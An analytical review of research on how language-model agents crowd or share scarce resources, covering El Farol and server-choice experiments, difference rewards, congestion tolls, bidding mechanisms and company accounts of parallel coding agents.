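Accuracy can also matter more than diversity. In one of the hiring simulations by Kim and colleagues, firms did best with the latest model from each of several companies, even though these models were more alike than randomly chosen ones, and worst when they all used the same model. Applicants who found a job got firms they liked better when all firms used one model, because the same applicants received several offers and could choose between them.

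### Is shared training the cause?

There is fairly strong evidence that shared inputs can make agents choose alike, because when Ezaki and colleagues tested shared against private numbers, they used the same prompts and changed only how they grouped them. Each group contained copies of a single model, so their comparisons between models show that models differ but not what happens when different models are in the same group.

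The evidence on sharing a model comes mainly from the divergence treatment, where copies of the same model agreed 27% of the time and different models agreed 9% of the time. Apart from sampling error, different models cannot agree more often on average than copies do, so only the size of the drop is informative. The drop is large, but a two-player game with no fixed capacities may not predict how 50 agents will split between two roads. Johnson varied the mix of models within a crowding game, but replacing one model with another changes the architecture and training method as well as the data, so such a comparison cannot isolate the effect of training data.

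Blankenstein and colleagues changed training data directly by continuing to train Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 3.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about a single language-identification tool. The model chose this tool in 0.6% of cases before the extra training, 12.2% after a third of it and 12.8% by the end. Training data can therefore create a preference, but the experiment covered only one model and one tool, with no penalty for crowding. An equal share would have been 20%, so the extra training brought a rarely chosen tool closer to an even split. Widely copied text about an already popular tool would presumably move choices further from an even split.

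None of these studies varies the training data in a crowding game. Overlapping data are a plausible reason why different companies' models choose alike, but Jiang and colleagues also list two other possible causes: alignment training, which adjusts a model to human preferences, and contamination, for example with text that other models wrote. Researchers could separate these causes by training several models with the same architecture and method, some on the same text and some on separate collections, and then giving them identical prompts to choose between the two servers.

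## Capability, diversity and scarcity

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more of each other's mistakes. If capable agents also make similar choices, they might crowd a scarce resource more than weaker agents would. Two papers from Neil Johnson's laboratory at George Washington University claim that they do crowd it more. Mori and Johnson (February 2026) compared large and small commercial models, and Johnson (March 2026) gave groups of very small models different ways to learn and organize.

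### Large models against coin flips

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two places per round. An agent scored +1 if it requested a place and requests stayed within capacity, or if it stayed out and requests exceeded capacity. Otherwise it scored −1. The prompt gave the number of players, the capacity, the agent's own results and the attendance in the last five to ten rounds. It also included an instruction to choose the winning action as often as possible and one of six personalities, such as cautious, optimistic or neutral.

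The small models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, and the large ones were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With four agents and two places, groups of large models overloaded in 72.5% of rounds and groups of small models in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin flip would overload in 31.25% of rounds.

But agents that pursue their own score have a reason to request a place more than half the time. An agent that requests a place wins if at most one of the other three does the same, while an agent that stays out wins only if all three others request one. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, these chances are equal, and each agent requests a place about 65% of the time. The table compares this equilibrium with the experiment. The last column gives the request rate at which independent agents would overload equally often.

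| Group of four | Rounds with overload | Equivalent request rate |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | 72.5% | 74% |
| Symmetric mixed equilibrium | 57% | 65% |
| Small models | 53.8% | 64% |
| Coin flips | 31.25% | 50% |

The small models therefore overloaded the system about as often as the theory predicts for self-interested agents, and only the large ones clearly exceeded that level. The scoring rule also does little to discourage overload. Suppose three agents request a place every round and the fourth stays out, so the system always overloads. If one of the three stayed out instead, the overload would end and that agent would lose for staying out, so none of them gains by switching on its own.

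A ten-point difference in request rates is enough to separate the large models from the small ones, and personality alone had much larger effects. When three large-model agents shared one place, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds, contrarians in 70%, trend-followers in 81% and optimists in 89%. Mori and Johnson warn that the runs with large and small models may have differed in their mix of personalities and in how the code added randomness. In some runs, the code reversed 15% of choices. They give no confidence intervals for the comparison, and size is also confounded with age and training method, since Claude 3 Haiku is more than a year older than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

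Mori and Johnson suggest that capable models reason alike and so make correlated choices, but their own diversity measure gives little support for this. For three agents, the measure ranges from 1 if their choices always move together to 3 if they are uncorrelated. Groups with a single personality scored between 2.88 and 2.98, compared with 2.80 for coin flips, although the measure treats an agent that never changes its choice as uncorrelated. The overload can also occur without correlation. Three independent agents that each request the single place 80% of the time overload it in 90% of rounds, about as often as the optimists did. Like the warned drivers, the agents in the study mainly seem to share a strong preference.

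### Three types of agent

Mori and Johnson used a clustering algorithm to sort all 154 agents into three types by how they behaved:

| | Opportunistic | Aggressive | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of agents | 48.1% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Rounds in which the agent requested a place | 85% | 59% | 20% |
| Requests that succeeded | 13% | 62% | 10% |
| Rounds in which it requested a place during an overload | 74% | 21% | 18% |
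| Longest wait for a place, on average | 35 rounds | 11 rounds | 74 rounds |

No type requested a place at a steady rate close to capacity divided by the number of agents. The agents could not communicate or recognize each other, so the types, which the paper calls "tribes", are agents with similar habits rather than groups that the agents formed. The types partly reflect the prompts. About three quarters of optimists and trend-followers became Opportunistic, and 58% of cautious agents became Conservative. Waiting times are hard to compare because some runs lasted more than three times as long as others.

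The overload figures are difficult to reconcile with the figures for Aggressive agents. Of the 20 large-model agents in groups of four, 19 were Aggressive, a type that requested a place during an overload in only 21% of rounds on average. With two places, an overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so if groups overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, their members must have contributed in at least 54% of rounds on average. Given the 21% average for the type, these 19 agents could have averaged at most 46%, even if the other 23 Aggressive agents never contributed to an overload. Unless the runs differed greatly in length, the two sets of figures must describe different runs, or one of them is wrong.

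### Seven small models and five levels

Johnson used seven agents and one to six places. The agents were two copies of GPT-2, one GPT-2 Medium, and two models each from the Pythia and OPT families. These models had 124 to 410 million parameters, tiny by current standards. They received no instructions. Each model read a string of digits giving recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and predicted the next digit.

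Code outside the agent then added up the probabilities that the model gave to every digit from 0 up to the capacity, C. The sum, f, is the forecast chance that demand will fit. Each agent also had a disposition p between 0 and 1, and it tried to get a place with probability

p·f + (1 − p)(1 − f).

If f = 0.2, an agent with p = 1 follows the forecast and tries 20% of the time, while an agent with p = 0 does the opposite and tries 80% of the time. An agent with p = 0.5 tries half the time whatever the forecast. The reward rule was the same as Mori and Johnson's.

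Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | How agents decide |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical | They try with probability C/N, where N is the number of agents |
| 2 | Identical | They use forecasts, and their dispositions adapt to rewards |
| 3 | Different | They always follow their forecasts (p = 1) |
| 4 | Different | They use forecasts, and their dispositions adapt to rewards |
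| 5 | Different | As at level 4, but they also form groups |

Johnson calculated level 1 mathematically and ran levels 3 to 5 for 500 rounds with each of 20 random seeds. With fewer than four places, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most. With four or more places, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overload fell to almost zero as capacity grew. The curves for all five levels crossed near C/N = 0.5, and they also crossed there with 11 and 15 agents. He concludes that sophistication increases overload when resources are scarce and reduces it when they are abundant.

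### How much of the crossover is arithmetic

Level 1 has an advantage that has nothing to do with simplicity. Johnson set its access probability to C/N, so average demand always equals capacity. With seven agents and one place, the chance of overload is

1 − (6/7)⁷ − 7 × (1/7) × (6/7)⁶ ≈ 26%.

Agents at the other levels know neither C nor N. Capacity affects their choices through f, but at levels 4 and 5 this effect can cancel out. If all agents have the same forecast and an average disposition p̄, expected demand is

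N(p̄f + (1 − p̄)(1 − f)).

When p̄ = ½, expected demand is N/2 whatever the forecast, because a change in f shifts demand from followers and demand from agents that do the opposite by equal amounts in opposite directions. Johnson spaced the seven starting dispositions evenly from 0 to 1, so their average was ½ and expected demand was 3.5, whether there was one place or six.

The simplest group with this average demand is seven agents that flip fair coins. The table compares this group with level 1. Unused places are the share of capacity left free because too few agents tried.

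| Places | Overload at level 1 | Overload with fair coins | Unused at level 1 | Unused with fair coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% | 34% | 1% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% | 23% | 4% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% | 17% | 10% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% | 13% | 20% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% | 9% | 31% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% | 6% | 42% |

Agents that flip fair coins do worse than level 1 agents with up to three places and better with four or more, the same pattern Johnson reports for his most sophisticated agents. The coin-flipping agents use no model, learning or grouping. With one place, they exceed capacity in 94% of rounds, close to the 91.5% Johnson measured at level 5.

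The cancellation is exact only at the start, before dispositions adapt, but Johnson's results suggest that it largely persists at level 5. In a typical run with two places, three agents became followers, three did the opposite of their forecasts and one stayed in between, so the average disposition remained near one half. If all seven strongly expected an overload, the three followers would hold back, the three that do the opposite would try, and the seventh would try half the time. Demand would then be three or four in every round, which always overloads two places and never overloads four. Johnson also reports that demand stayed at around three to four even when there was room for more.

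The high overload under scarcity at level 4 suggests that learning did not lower demand nearly enough to match capacity. Different forecasts could also shift average demand, particularly since the GPT-2 models started as followers and the Pythia models started as the opposite.

Level 3 needs another explanation, since its agents all have p = 1 and try with probability f. If their forecasts are accurate and they choose independently, then with one place f would be about 0.31, and the group would overload in the other 69% of rounds. That rate is between those of levels 1 and 5, which is where Johnson places level 3. Even perfect forecasts therefore lead to frequent overload if agents use the chance of finding room as their probability of going. At level 2, Johnson attributes the overload to herds of up to seven agents, so correlation could matter more there.

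The comparison also changes if unused capacity counts. With six places, agents that flip fair coins almost never overload the resource, but they leave 42% of the places empty, compared with 6% at level 1. Near-zero overload may therefore mean only that too few agents tried. For a city with seven electric vehicles, Johnson advises running identical cheap software if there are two charging stations, and investing in varied models and learning if there are five. An operator that knows the number of vehicles and stations could instead give any agent a suitable access probability.

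### Winners, groups and variety

When there was only one place, Johnson's level 5 followers won 84.2% of rounds, mostly by staying out when the place was overloaded, which happened in 91.5% of rounds. Under the access formula, the forecast chance of finding room should be low when recent demand is three or four, so followers hold back, while the agents that do the opposite crowd the place and lose.

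Under this reward rule, overload can also increase the group's total wins. If exactly one of the seven agents tries, it wins and the other six lose. If two try, there is an overload, but the five that stayed out win. If all seven agents try with the same probability, their total wins are highest when that probability is about 0.4, which leads to overload in 84% of rounds. At the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each agent tries about 18% of the time and overload occurs in 37% of rounds. So self-interest under this rule doesn't by itself explain why overload was as frequent as Johnson measured.

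The groups at level 5 come from code that Johnson added around the models. The code groups agents with similar dispositions, tracks each agent's loyalty and moves an agent to another group when its loyalty falls below a threshold. With 15 agents, the code reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points at C/N = 0.40 but increased it by 8.9 points at 0.67. Johnson leaves open whether agents would form such groups without the added code.

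Johnson also claims that a greater variety of models increases overload when resources are scarce. Comparing level 3 with level 1 seems to support this, but the comparison is uneven because only level 1 has the correct average demand built in. Levels 2 and 4 are a fairer comparison because agents at both adapt their dispositions. Under scarcity, the varied models at level 4 overloaded less often than the identical ones at level 2, which fits the evidence that different models agree less often than copies of the same model do. However, Johnson could calculate level 2 mathematically but ran level 4 with real models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety either.

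### A bar with company and no payoff

In these experiments, agents could not talk to each other and received a score for every choice. Takata and colleagues changed both conditions in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*. They placed 20 GPT-4o agents at random on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with a bar in the middle. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent could move one square or stay, send a message to nearby agents and write itself a short memory. The prompt included no task or payoff. Agents in the bar learned only whether it was comfortable or crowded, with 12 or more agents counting as crowded.

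Most agents went to the bar anyway. In all ten runs, attendance rose to 12 and then tended to settle slightly above it, so the bar was often crowded. Agents inside responded only partly to the crowding, choosing to stay put in 76.5% of their actions when the bar was comfortable and in 42.4% when it was crowded. Those who had been there longest when it first became crowded were the least likely to leave.

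The agents' messages suggest social motives. Agents invited others along, waited outside for company and praised the atmosphere despite the crowd. One repeatedly left to make room for others. In a separate run with different starting positions, whole groups agreed to leave together. When the researchers replaced the word "bar" with "library", agents mostly went in one by one instead of gathering outside first, and they used the word "together" much less often. The model had apparently learned from its training text that people go to bars for company, and this partly took the place of a payoff.

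Agents outside also stayed put more often when the bar was crowded, in 81.2% of actions compared with 39.0% when it wasn't. Takata and colleagues interpret this as waiting for conditions to improve. But agents outside couldn't see whether the bar was crowded or receive messages from inside, so they could have learned about the crowding only from agents that had left. Crowding also came later in each run, when the agents still outside may already have settled into groups.

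In Takata and colleagues' study, attendance above the threshold is not clearly a failure, since no one had told the agents to avoid crowds. The study also can't show whether capability helps, because it used only one model. Takata and colleagues leave open whether larger models would do better.

### Capability in other experiments

Some models have made the opposite mistake from Mori and Johnson's agents and left capacity unused. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024) put ten copies of a model in an El Farol game with room for 60% of them and scored how close attendance came to capacity, on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-4 scored 23 because it stayed home too often, while the weaker GPT-3.5 scored about 73. Llama 3.1 405B made the same mistake as GPT-4 and did worse overall than its smaller 70B version. GPT-3.5 went about half the time whatever the capacity, so its higher score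 doesn't show that it understood the game better. These models are now old, but they show that a stronger model can waste capacity instead of overloading it.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes studies in which more capable models gave less varied answers. This could lead copies of the same model either to crowd a resource or to leave it empty.

More recent models don't show a consistent disadvantage. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in one-round games in which each agent knew the others ran on the same model. A score of 0 matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst. In two-player games that reward different choices, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna scored well above 0, while several much smaller open models scored below −0.5. If a game treats all options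 alike, two copies that use the same probabilities cannot score above 0 on average, so the two successful models must have relied on some difference between the copies, perhaps their roles as players 1 and 2.

Among the open models, which had between 1 and 14 billion parameters, size did not predict success. In two-option congestion games between two small teams, DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 0.51 and Gemma 4 e4B, which has about 4 billion effective parameters, scored 0.49, while most of the others scored below 0. With three options, even these two fell slightly below 0. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so those models' success with one partner may not carry over to larger groups.

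In another experiment, reported in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), players claimed items without communicating and lost out if both claimed the same one. The larger of two GPT-oss models made fewer contested claims and earned more, but additional reasoning did not help. Ezaki and colleagues likewise found no consistent effect of reasoning in their road experiments. In their server experiments, however, the large Claude Opus 5.5 did no better than the small Haiku 5.5.

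Capable models can also fail for reasons unrelated to crowding. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, asked ten copies of a model to maximize the group's revenue by sharing information, with no penalty to the sender. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many tasks as a simple program that always shared, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%. Across eight models, general capability was almost unrelated to the result. When the program answered all requests for information automatically, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the tasks but often didn't share.

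Scarcity also does not always hurt agents. *The Energy Society* (2026) describes agents that spend energy on deciding what to do and earn it by completing jobs. When the researchers halved the number of jobs per round from 12 to six, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but the three small ones remained active throughout. In the cooperative setting, two agents earned more energy per unit spent with six jobs than with 12, possibly because a shorter list made good jobs easier to find.

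None of these experiments isolates the effect of capability on crowding. Johnson's levels change the code around the models, but the models are equally small at every level. Mori and Johnson compare stronger and weaker models, but their result could come from prompts that made some agents request a place more often. A more capable model can reduce crowding if it works out how often to go or finds a usable difference between copies, but it can worsen crowding if it settles more firmly on one choice. The evidence so far does not support a general rule that more capable agents overload scarce resources more.

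## Rewards, prices and assignment rules that spread demand

Using a more capable model does not reliably make agents spread out, so an operator may have to change their rewards, charge them for crowding others, or assign work to them directly.

### Rewarding agents for what they add

In the server game, an agent gains from getting a place even if it takes that place from another agent. A difference reward removes this conflict by paying each agent the group's result minus the result the group would have had without it. If G is the group's result and G₋ᵢ is the result without agent i, the reward is

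Dᵢ = G − G₋ᵢ.

Agent i's choice cannot affect G₋ᵢ, because G₋ᵢ is calculated without agent i. So if agent i changes its choice and the others keep theirs, Dᵢ changes by exactly as much as G. The group's result, G, therefore serves as the potential in place of Rosenthal's, and any move that raises the moving agent's reward also raises G.

Suppose eight of the nine agents have chosen server A and complete six jobs without the ninth. If the ninth agent also chooses A, the group still completes six, so that agent's reward is 0. If it chooses B, the group completes seven, so its reward is 1. The table shows this case and three others.

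| The other eight agents (A, B) | Ninth agent's own chance at A and at B | Its difference reward at A and at B |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 0.67 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 7, 1 | 0.75 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| 6, 2 | 0.86 and 0.67 | 0 and 0 |
| 5, 3 | 1 and 0.50 | 1 and 0 |

In the third row, the other agents already fill all eight places, so the ninth adds nothing wherever it goes.

With difference rewards, agents that choose at random are in equilibrium when one more request is equally likely to fill an empty place at either server. This happens when each agent chooses A with probability 0.741. This symmetric equilibrium gives 7.40 jobs, matching the independent-choice benchmark, compared with 7.29 under ordinary payoffs.

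Difference rewards do not stop agents from moving together. If each of the nine expects the other eight to choose A, each calculates a reward of 1 for choosing B. All nine then go to B, complete two jobs and earn nothing.

### Why the best group result can look unfair

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the difference reward on a version of El Farol with 168 agents. Each week, every agent picked one of seven nights. A night with y visitors was worth y × e^(−y/6) to the group, which is highest with six visitors, so there were four times too many agents for all nights to be ideal. The agents learned from one of three rewards:

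| Reward | Group result in a typical run, week 2,000 |
|---|---|
| An equal share of the night's value | 3.25 |
| The whole group's result | 6.01 |
| The difference reward | 13.05 |

Agents rewarded for the whole group's result also reached the optimum, but they took about 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. They learned more slowly because the effect of one agent's choice is hard to detect in a total that 167 others also affect.

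With the difference reward, six agents went on each of six nights and the other 132 all went on the seventh. Those 132 stay because each earns almost exactly 0, while an agent that moved to a six-agent night would slightly lower that night's value and earn about −0.03. If agents instead split each night's value equally, the agent that moved would earn 0.31, so agents leave the crowded night until every night is overcrowded.

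A company that owns all 168 agents might accept this result, but 132 separate customers would not. The same pattern appears in other tests. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that the best result in both of the main benchmarks comes from overcrowding one resource and keeping the rest at their ideal level.

Agents can also fail to learn the best result. In *Resource Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning in Multiagent Congestion Problems*, Malialis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) had 100 agents choose among six sections of a beach, each ideal for six visitors. Agents had five moves and could move only to a neighbouring section. Difference rewards worked better than rewarding agents for their local result or for the result across all agents, but never reached the optimum. The researchers reached it when they grouped sections and penalized agents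 in an overcrowded section according to how crowded its group was. This method requires the designer to find a suitable grouping. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* also found that difference rewards inform agents better than this method does on road networks, where taking one route adds traffic to others.

When pools are separate, an agent can compute its difference reward knowing only how many agents chose its pool and how the pool's value depends on that number. The reward is the pool's value minus the value it would have with one agent fewer.

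The calculation is harder when language-model agents build on each other's work. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) explains that the designer must either rerun the environment without the agent's action or use a model to estimate what would have happened. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a team's results with and without one agent, but could not do this for the agent that wrote the final answer, since no answer would remain. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) points out that a report written without one agent's findings comes from a situation that does not occur in normal use, so the difference partly measures how well the final writer copes with the missing findings.

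### Giving the group's result some weight

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026), in *Socially-Weighted Alignment*, let agents keep their own goals but give the group's result some weight when they choose. In their game, n agents share one resource with capacity C, and each decides how much of it to demand. If agent i demands xᵢ and total demand is X, its reward is

xᵢ − (β/n) × max(0, X − C),

where β sets how much damage overload does. Above capacity, one more unit is worth 1 to the agent that demands it and costs the group β. If β is greater than 1, the group loses, but the agent bears only β/n of the damage. If β is less than n, each agent therefore gains by demanding as much as it can.

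Each agent now gives its own reward a weight of 1 − λ and the group's average reward a weight of λ. Above capacity, one more unit changes the agent's own reward by 1 − β/n and the average by (1 − β)/n. The agent has no reason to demand more if

(1 − λ)(1 − β/n) + λ(1 − β)/n ≤ 0,

which simplifies to

λ ≥ (n − β)/(n − 1).

With five agents, the threshold is 0.85 for β = 1.6 and 0.5 for β = 3. In large groups it is close to 1. With 100 agents and β = 1.6, it is 0.994, so agents must almost ignore their own reward. An operator can use this threshold to predict when agents will stop adding to an overload, but not how they will divide themselves between several pools.

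Mumcu and Yilmaz tested the rule on five small language models, using five agents, a capacity of 20 and 20 rounds. With β = 1.6, overload was frequent at low λ and fell most sharply near λ = 0.85, although the drop was gradual for some models and abrupt for others. Total reward rose over the same range, so agents were not simply demanding very little. They also tested one model with β = 3, and overload persisted below λ = 0.5 but disappeared at or above it.

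The language models had a small part in these decisions. They proposed possible demands, and a formula scored each proposal and picked the best. The formula for the agent's own interest was also simpler than the one in the theory, because it divided the demand by the maximum allowed and left out the agent's share of the damage. With the scores as the paper defines them, extra demand stops paying at

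λ = 1 / (1 + (β − 1)m/w),

where m is the maximum demand and w is a fixed value that scales the group score. This threshold also falls as β rises, but it does not depend on the number of agents. Since every test used five agents, the experiment does not show whether the threshold rises with group size as the theorem predicts.

To compute the group score, an agent needs the capacity, β, the number of agents and an estimate of the others' future demand. The experiment used a moving average of past demand as the estimate. Mumcu and Yilmaz note that a noisy or delayed estimate may weaken the effect. An estimate that all agents share could also make them cut back and return at the same time, as the public reports did on the two roads.

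### Charging for the delay an agent causes

A congestion toll turns the difference reward into a price. If n agents use a pool and each waits d(n), one agent fewer would reduce the total waiting time by

n × d(n) − (n − 1) × d(n − 1) = d(n) + (n − 1)(d(n) − d(n − 1)).

The first term on the right is the agent's own wait, which it bears with or without the toll. The second is the extra waiting the agent causes others, which the toll charges it for.

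Without a toll, everyone in the earlier example with two search tools uses the fast one and waits 60 seconds. In a large group, each user of the fast tool adds a total of 60x seconds to the others' waits, where x is the share of agents using it. If the toll equals that added wait, half the agents use the fast tool, wait 30 seconds and pay the equivalent of another 30. The other half use the slow tool, wait 60 seconds and pay nothing, so nobody gains by switching.

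The average wait falls from 60 to 45 seconds, but each agent's wait plus any toll is still equivalent to 60 seconds, and the whole gain goes to the operator as toll revenue. If the operator divides that revenue equally among all agents, each agent's total falls to the equivalent of 45 seconds.

To set the toll, the operator has to know how quickly delay rises with use and how much money a second is worth to the agents. Agents have to know the price, or learn it from experience.

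Tolls can destabilize agents that learn from costs. On the two identical roads, a toll for the delay caused to others doubles the cost difference between the roads, which has the same effect as doubling the traffic. Drivers who cut their probability of taking a road by 3% per minute settle without the toll, but oscillate if they treat the toll like travel time. The toll cannot improve the equilibrium here because an even split is already the best outcome.

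A posted price is also public information. In the server game's independent-choice benchmark, agents have an 86% chance of a place at A and a 71% chance at B, so a fee for A worth about 0.15 of a job would make the benchmark an equilibrium. But copies of one model could all ignore the fee or all move to B. Ezaki and colleagues did not test prices.

### Bidding for a share

The Kelly mechanism, which Frank Kelly proposed for data networks in 1997, lets agents set the price through their bids. Each agent pays its bid and receives a proportional share of the resource. If two agents bid 3 and 1, they get three quarters and one quarter. The shares always add up to the available capacity, so high demand raises the price per unit instead of overloading the pool. This works for bandwidth or processor time, which the operator can divide freely. For a server that takes whole jobs, each agent's share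 would have to become its chance of winning the server in a lottery.

The operator needs to know only the bids, not what the resource is worth to each agent. If agents treat the price as fixed, the resource goes where it is worth most. But a large agent can see that a higher bid raises the price for everyone, including itself, so it bids less than it would if the price were fixed.

Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to one agent and 1 to another, and the value each agent gets is proportional to its share. The best allocation gives everything to the first agent, for a total value of 2. In the Nash equilibrium, the agents bid 4/9 and 2/9, so they get two thirds and one third. The total value is then 1.67, a loss of 17%.

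Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved in 2004 that the loss is never more than a quarter, provided that each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to an agent than the one before. The loss approaches a quarter as the number of agents grows, if the whole resource is worth 1 to one agent and ½ to each of the others. In the limit, the first agent gets half the resource, which is worth ½ to it, and the others share the other half, which is worth ¼ to them, so the total value is ¾ instead of 1.

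### Language models as bidders

Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, ran this mechanism with agents built on Gemini Pro. In one version, two agents each valued the whole resource at 2. In equilibrium, each bids 0.5, gets half the resource and nets 0.5. In one run, the agents cut these bids to 0.1 and 0.2, and both gained. If both had bid 0.1, each would have netted 0.9.

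How the agents behaved depended heavily on the prompt and on what they could see:

| Condition | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximize this round's payoff only | They reached the Nash equilibrium |
| Maximize the total over several rounds, with no advice | They changed their actions slowly, and results depended on the first move |
| No information about the number of rounds | They behaved unstably, and models differed |
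| Ten rounds, with advice to cooperate | They lowered their bids and approached the best joint payoff |
| Several agents that see only the total of all actions | They behaved erratically and did not approach the best joint payoff |

The agents were told that if everyone lowered their bids by the same factor, the shares would stay the same and everyone would save money. They were also told to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. The low bids therefore show that the agents could carry out a cooperative plan, but not that they would have come up with it themselves.

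In a second game, agents chose quantities and the price rose with the total. Two agents started at the equilibrium quantity of 5 each and moved to 3.75 within five rounds, which raised each agent's payoff from 25 to about 28. Cooperation weakened near the end, and in the last round an agent played its best response. Cooperation broke down when one agent valued the good much more than the other did.

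Agents can bid less without the resource being put to better use. Yao and colleagues measure an agent's payoff after subtracting its bid, whereas the limit of a quarter applies to the value of the allocation, with payments counted as transfers to the operator. Two equal agents each get half the resource whether they both bid 0.5 or 0.1, so cooperation saves them money at the operator's expense. If agents with values of 2 and 1 bid equally out of fairness, the total value would be 1.5, less than the 1.67 at the Nash equilibrium.

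### A provider that learns to set prices

An operator that does not know how agents respond to prices might try to learn it. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* describes a bar that adjusts its discount each week based on past attendance and revenue. Customers see who else is there only when they go, so those who stay home have to rely on what they saw on earlier visits. Those visits may give a distorted picture if customers tend to go on quieter nights.

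If the bar and its customers are counted as one group, payments between them cancel out. Changing the price therefore helps the group only if it brings attendance closer to the best level. But the bar maximizes its own profit and may charge more than that level requires, leaving places empty. According to the paper, strategic pricing is most likely to help where attendance would otherwise vary widely.

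Learning on both sides can also create a cycle. A large discount fills the bar, customers have a bad evening and stay away, and the bar responds with another discount. The paper presents only a conceptual model, with no simulations or data, and it assumes rather than proves that learning converges.

### Random delays and partial switching

An operator can also spread demand by changing when agents act, without changing payoffs. Suppose ten agents fail at the same moment to reach a tool that can serve two requests per second. If all ten try again one second later, two succeed. If each instead waits a random whole number of seconds between one and five, an average of about 7.6 succeed on their next attempt. Each agent needs to know only that its own request failed, although a good range for the delay depends on how many others are waiting. Mumcu and Yilmaz point out that without such delays,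 agents that share one access key to a service can exceed its rate limit and lock out the whole group.

Delays don't help in the last round before a deadline, because agents have no time left to wait. They also don't help agents that keep returning to the same pool find a better one.

To move agents between pools without a rush, each can switch with a probability that depends on the size of the imbalance. Vemula and Biswas (2025), in *Efficient strategy for Parallel Minority Games*, simulated agents with simple programmed rules that each had two options out of 101. In one version, an agent at the more crowded of its options switched with probability

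(number here − number there) / (2 × number here).

When the two roads are split 47 to 3, this probability is 44/94, or about 47%. On average, 22 of the 47 drivers move, which leaves 25 on each road.

In the simulations, agents spread out most evenly when they compared the current crowd with the crowd they remembered from their last visit to the other option. Their memories differed in age, so they did not all rush to an option that had just emptied. But the spread took much longer to improve, and the agents stopped moving before they reached the best split because some stayed in a crowd after remembering a worse one elsewhere. Language-model agents would probably need code to carry out such rules, since Sol and Gemini agents did not follow a stated probability when the prompt contained no source of randomness.

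### Sixteen agents and one bug

Two accounts from companies show how agents divide a pool of programming tasks. The agents received no reward for avoiding each other's tasks, so the accounts show problems with dividing work but not how agents respond when crowding lowers the reward.

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes 16 agents at Anthropic that wrote a C compiler. They worked for about two weeks without a coordinating agent. To claim a task, an agent wrote a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system accepted the first claim and the second agent had to pick another.

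The lock worked while there were many separate failing tests. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Running 16 agents brought no benefit because a lock cannot divide work that the agents treat as one task.

Carlini solved the problem by giving the agents different bugs to find. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault was in the files that the new compiler had handled, so agents could work on bugs in different files. Random differences in the agents' inputs separated them, as the private numbers did in the server experiments, but here they also divided one task into many.

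### Twenty agents waiting for one file

Lin, at the programming software company Cursor, reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that locks had slowed agents down. The agents had equal roles and used a shared file to see what others were doing and to claim tasks. They held locks too long, forgot to release them or changed the file without a lock. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have, or one to three according to Lin's longer account, *Towards self-driving codebases*.

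Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, whereas Cursor's agents had to lock the file that listed all the tasks. Only one agent could use that file at a time, so locking, which was meant to prevent crowding, caused crowding at the file.

Cursor next let agents read the file freely but rejected an agent's change if the file had changed since that agent read it. This reduced the waiting, but agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The company then gave the agents separate roles. Planners created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue.

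The first versions of this structure had bottlenecks too. One plan for the whole project made everyone wait for the slowest worker, and a single agent with too many duties stopped assigning enough work. An agent that checked and merged all changes held up hundreds of workers. In the final design, planners could hand parts of the project to subplanners, and workers handled conflicts themselves. The system peaked at about 1,000 code changes per hour.

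Cursor's agents also crowded onto single bugs. When every change had to be error-free, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents tried to fix it at once. Cursor relieved the crowding by allowing a small, steady number of errors to be corrected later.

Neither company ran a controlled comparison. The teams used different models and worked on different projects, and Cursor changed several things along the way. The accounts therefore don't show that planners are generally better than locks.

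### Assigning jobs by capacity

A scheduler is a program that sends each job to a server with room for it. In the last round of the server game, it would send six jobs to A and two to B and hold back the ninth. The table compares the scheduler with other methods in that round, assuming the agents follow the rules.

| Method | What it needs to know | Jobs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random delay before a retry | That a request failed | No improvement, because there is no later round |
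| A lock for each of the eight places | Which places are still free | 8 |
| A planner that tells each agent where to go | Both capacities and which agents are waiting | 8 |
| A scheduler with current capacities | Both capacities and all requests | 8 |
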